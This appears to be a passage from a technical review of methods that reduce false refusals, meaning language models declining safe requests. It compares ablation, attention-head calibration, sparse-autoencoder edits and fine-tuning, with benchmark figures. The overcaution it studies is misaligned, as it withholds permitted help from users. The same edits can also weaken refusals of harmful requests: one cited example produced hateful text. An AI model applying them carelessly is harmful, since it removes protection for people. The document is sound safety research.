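Dabas and colleagues argue that steering methods, including the ablation method, shift every prompt's activations by the same amount, however closely the prompt resembles a harmful request. They say each prompt should instead get a shift just large enough to stop the false refusal.

This is a fair criticism of adding or subtracting a fixed vector, as SCANS does. It's mistaken about ablation. For a direction r̂ of length one, the three operations are

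fixed shift: x′ = x − c r̂

ablation: x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x)

ACTOR's target for safe prompts: x′ = x − α r̂(r̂·x)

In the first formula, c is the same for every prompt, whereas in the second the amount removed is r̂·x, the prompt's own component along the direction. ACTOR's target has the same form as ablation and is identical to it at α = 1.

Suppose a model refuses when the component along r̂ is above 2. The table shows what each operation does to three safe prompts, with c = 4 and α = 0.8.

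| Prompt | Before | Fixed shift | Ablation | ACTOR's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5: answers | −3.5: answers | 0: answers | 0.1: answers |
| Mildly alarming | 3: refuses | −1: answers | 0: answers | 0.6: answers |
| Very alarming | 7: refuses | 3: refuses | 0: answers | 1.4: answers |

The fixed shift pushes the ordinary prompt far outside its usual range and still doesn't fix the very alarming one. Ablation barely moves the ordinary prompt and removes the most from the very alarming one, which needs the most correction.

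As evidence for their objection, Dabas and colleagues report that a model they trained toward fixed shifts began to produce nonsense. This result is a good reason to avoid fixed shifts as training targets, but it is not evidence about ablation. The objection does apply to one experiment by Wang and colleagues, who added *v* to the activations and found that this also damaged general ability.

The argument is still partly right, because ablation removes the whole component even when removing a third would be enough, and so can discard information the model could have used. It also applies the same rule to harmful and safe prompts, and only orthogonalization protects refusals of the harmful ones. ACTOR instead trains the layer to move harmful prompts in the opposite direction from safe ones. This difference could explain ACTOR's lead better than the size of the shifts does.

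### Semantic Routing Calibration

Semantic Routing Calibration, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026), changes the outputs of selected attention heads. To find the heads, the researchers had GPT-4o write 30 pairs of questions that differ only in the noun, such as how to kill a process and how to kill someone. They ranked each head by how much more it attended to the noun in the safe question than in the harmful one, and selected the top 32 or 64, where 64 is about 6% of the heads in Llama 3 8B.

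The method checks whether the model's first token looks like the start of a refusal. If so, it multiplies the selected heads' outputs by a small number for that token; otherwise, the model replies as usual. The researchers describe this as suppressing the heads, but the number is −0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and −0.2 for Llama 3 8B, so in those models it reverses the outputs as well as shrinking them.

The method also runs the original model with a strict safety prompt. For the first token, it subtracts part of that model's scores to discourage a refusal, much as Self-CD does. For later tokens, it blends the two models' scores, giving the safety-prompted model a 70% weight in Llama 3 8B. This second stage is essential for safety. In one of the researchers' examples, changing the heads alone led the model to write hateful text it had previously refused to write, and the blending stopped it.

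Llama 3 8B's compliance with safe prompts rose from 59% to 86% on OR-Bench-Hard and from 79% to 99% on XSTest, while the share of harmful prompts it handled safely fell from 93% to 90%. In a separate test of which heads to change, false refusals fell from 52% to 13%, but safety fell from 99% to 88%, a larger loss than in either re-test of the ablation method.

### A re-test that changed the method

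Wang, Zhang and colleagues also report results for "Surgical", but their version differs from Wang and colleagues' original. Theirs adds the true-refusal vector, and it ablates the false-refusal vector with a weight of 0.1 to 0.5 instead of removing the whole component. The last three columns of the table give average compliance with safe prompts across five test sets, in percent.

| Model | Weight of added *v* | Weight of ablation | Start | "Surgical" | Semantic Routing Calibration |
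|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 76.6 | 71.4 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 70.8 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 80.4 | 77.0 | 94.6 |

"Surgical" raised Qwen2.5-7B's compliance on OR-Bench-Hard from 34% to 71% but lowered Llama 3 8B's from 59% to 53%.

Adding *v* makes a model refuse more, and Llama 3 8B received by far the largest addition, so its drop isn't surprising. But the size of the addition can't be the full explanation, because Qwen2.5-1.5B also got worse with a small addition and the strongest ablation. An ablation weight of 0.1 may also be stronger than it looks, because the edit repeats the partial removal after every block and the removals add up.

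The researchers chose the weights by tuning, so full ablation without the addition may have done worse in these models. They report no result for full ablation alone.

The starting models were different too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did their own safety training and used a plain instruction format instead of each model's chat template. Their Llama 3 8B answered 59% of OR-Bench-Hard before any edit, compared with 27.3% for the chat model that Wang and colleagues edited. Refusal may have a different direction in their model, and the method measures activations at the tokens after the user's text, which are different. The re-test is therefore weak evidence of how the original method works on Meta's chat model.

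### Sparse-autoencoder features

Another approach replaces the difference-in-means with a feature from a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few for each activation:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a fixed vector, each d is a feature's direction in the dictionary, and each f is that feature's strength. On any given prompt, most features have a strength of zero. To reduce false refusals, researchers would look for a feature that is strong on falsely refused prompts and weak on harmful ones, then subtract its contribution, f·d, from the activation.

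The edit is attractive because it does nothing when the feature is inactive. Ablation removes any component of an activation along *w*′, even one that comes from something unrelated. Editing a feature that responded only to alarming words in harmless contexts would be more selective than ablation.

Someone has to train the autoencoder first, which takes far more data and computation than averaging a few hundred activations. The dictionary may also have no single feature for false refusal, because it could split the behavior among several features or combine false and true refusals in one. Researchers could orthogonalize the chosen direction against *v* as before, but they would still need to test the model on harmful prompts. None of the comparisons above included a sparse-autoencoder method.

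### Reasoning models

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that in one such model, refusal of harmful requests depended on the written reasoning as well as the activations. The paper did not test false refusals.

If false refusals work the same way, editing the activations might be less reliable in these models, because their reasoning could lead them back to refusing a safe request. Reasoning might also prevent many false refusals, by establishing that a Python process is not a person before the model answers. The results for Qwen3-8B do not help to test either possibility, because that model can answer with or without written reasoning and Chen and colleagues do not state which they used.

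The extraction procedure would also need to change. The refusal score depends on the first token of the reply, but a reasoning model's first token usually begins the reasoning, long before any refusal. Researchers would have to score the start of the final answer instead, which means generating the reasoning for every prompt and every candidate direction. They would also have to choose whether to measure activations before or after the reasoning. Until someone tests this, there is no good reason to expect the published results to hold for reasoning models.

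### Choosing a remedy

Training can be very quick, so avoiding it is a smaller practical advantage of the edit than is often claimed. ACTOR took 4 minutes on one H100 processor for Llama 2 7B. GOAL took about 12 minutes on one A800, including the calculation of the harmful directions, and plain fine-tuning took under 10 minutes. In a large model, selecting a direction for ablation can take longer than that.

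Training needs more memory than running a model, and GOAL and plain fine-tuning also need good reference answers, which Chen and colleagues generated with GPT-4o. Anyone who wants a more or less cautious version has to train again, whereas with the edit they only need to change λ. Some users may prefer that flexibility even if compliance is a few points lower.

| Situation | Reasonable first choice |
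|---|---|
| An older open chat model with many false refusals, and no means of training it | Ablate *w*′ |
| The same model, with labeled prompts but no reference answers | ACTOR |
| The same model, with a few hundred prompts and good answers | Plain fine-tuning, then GOAL if the result is not good enough |
| A need to adjust caution after release | Ablate *w*′ at run time, with a tested range of λ |
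| A recent model that refuses few safe prompts | Leave it alone, or fine-tune on the prompts it gets wrong |
| A product that repeats a few benign tasks | A task-specific method such as SafeConstellations |
| A model available only through a company's interface | Reword the request or system prompt, and report the refusal |

The edit looks like a poor choice for Gemma 7B, even though the model's weights are open. In the test by Chen and colleagues, it raised compliance by about 6 points but nearly doubled harmful replies. GOAL raised compliance by 14 points on the same model and cut harmful replies by more than half. Someone without the means to train Gemma could try the edit, but should be prepared to discard it if a large test of harmful prompts shows the same increase in harmful replies.
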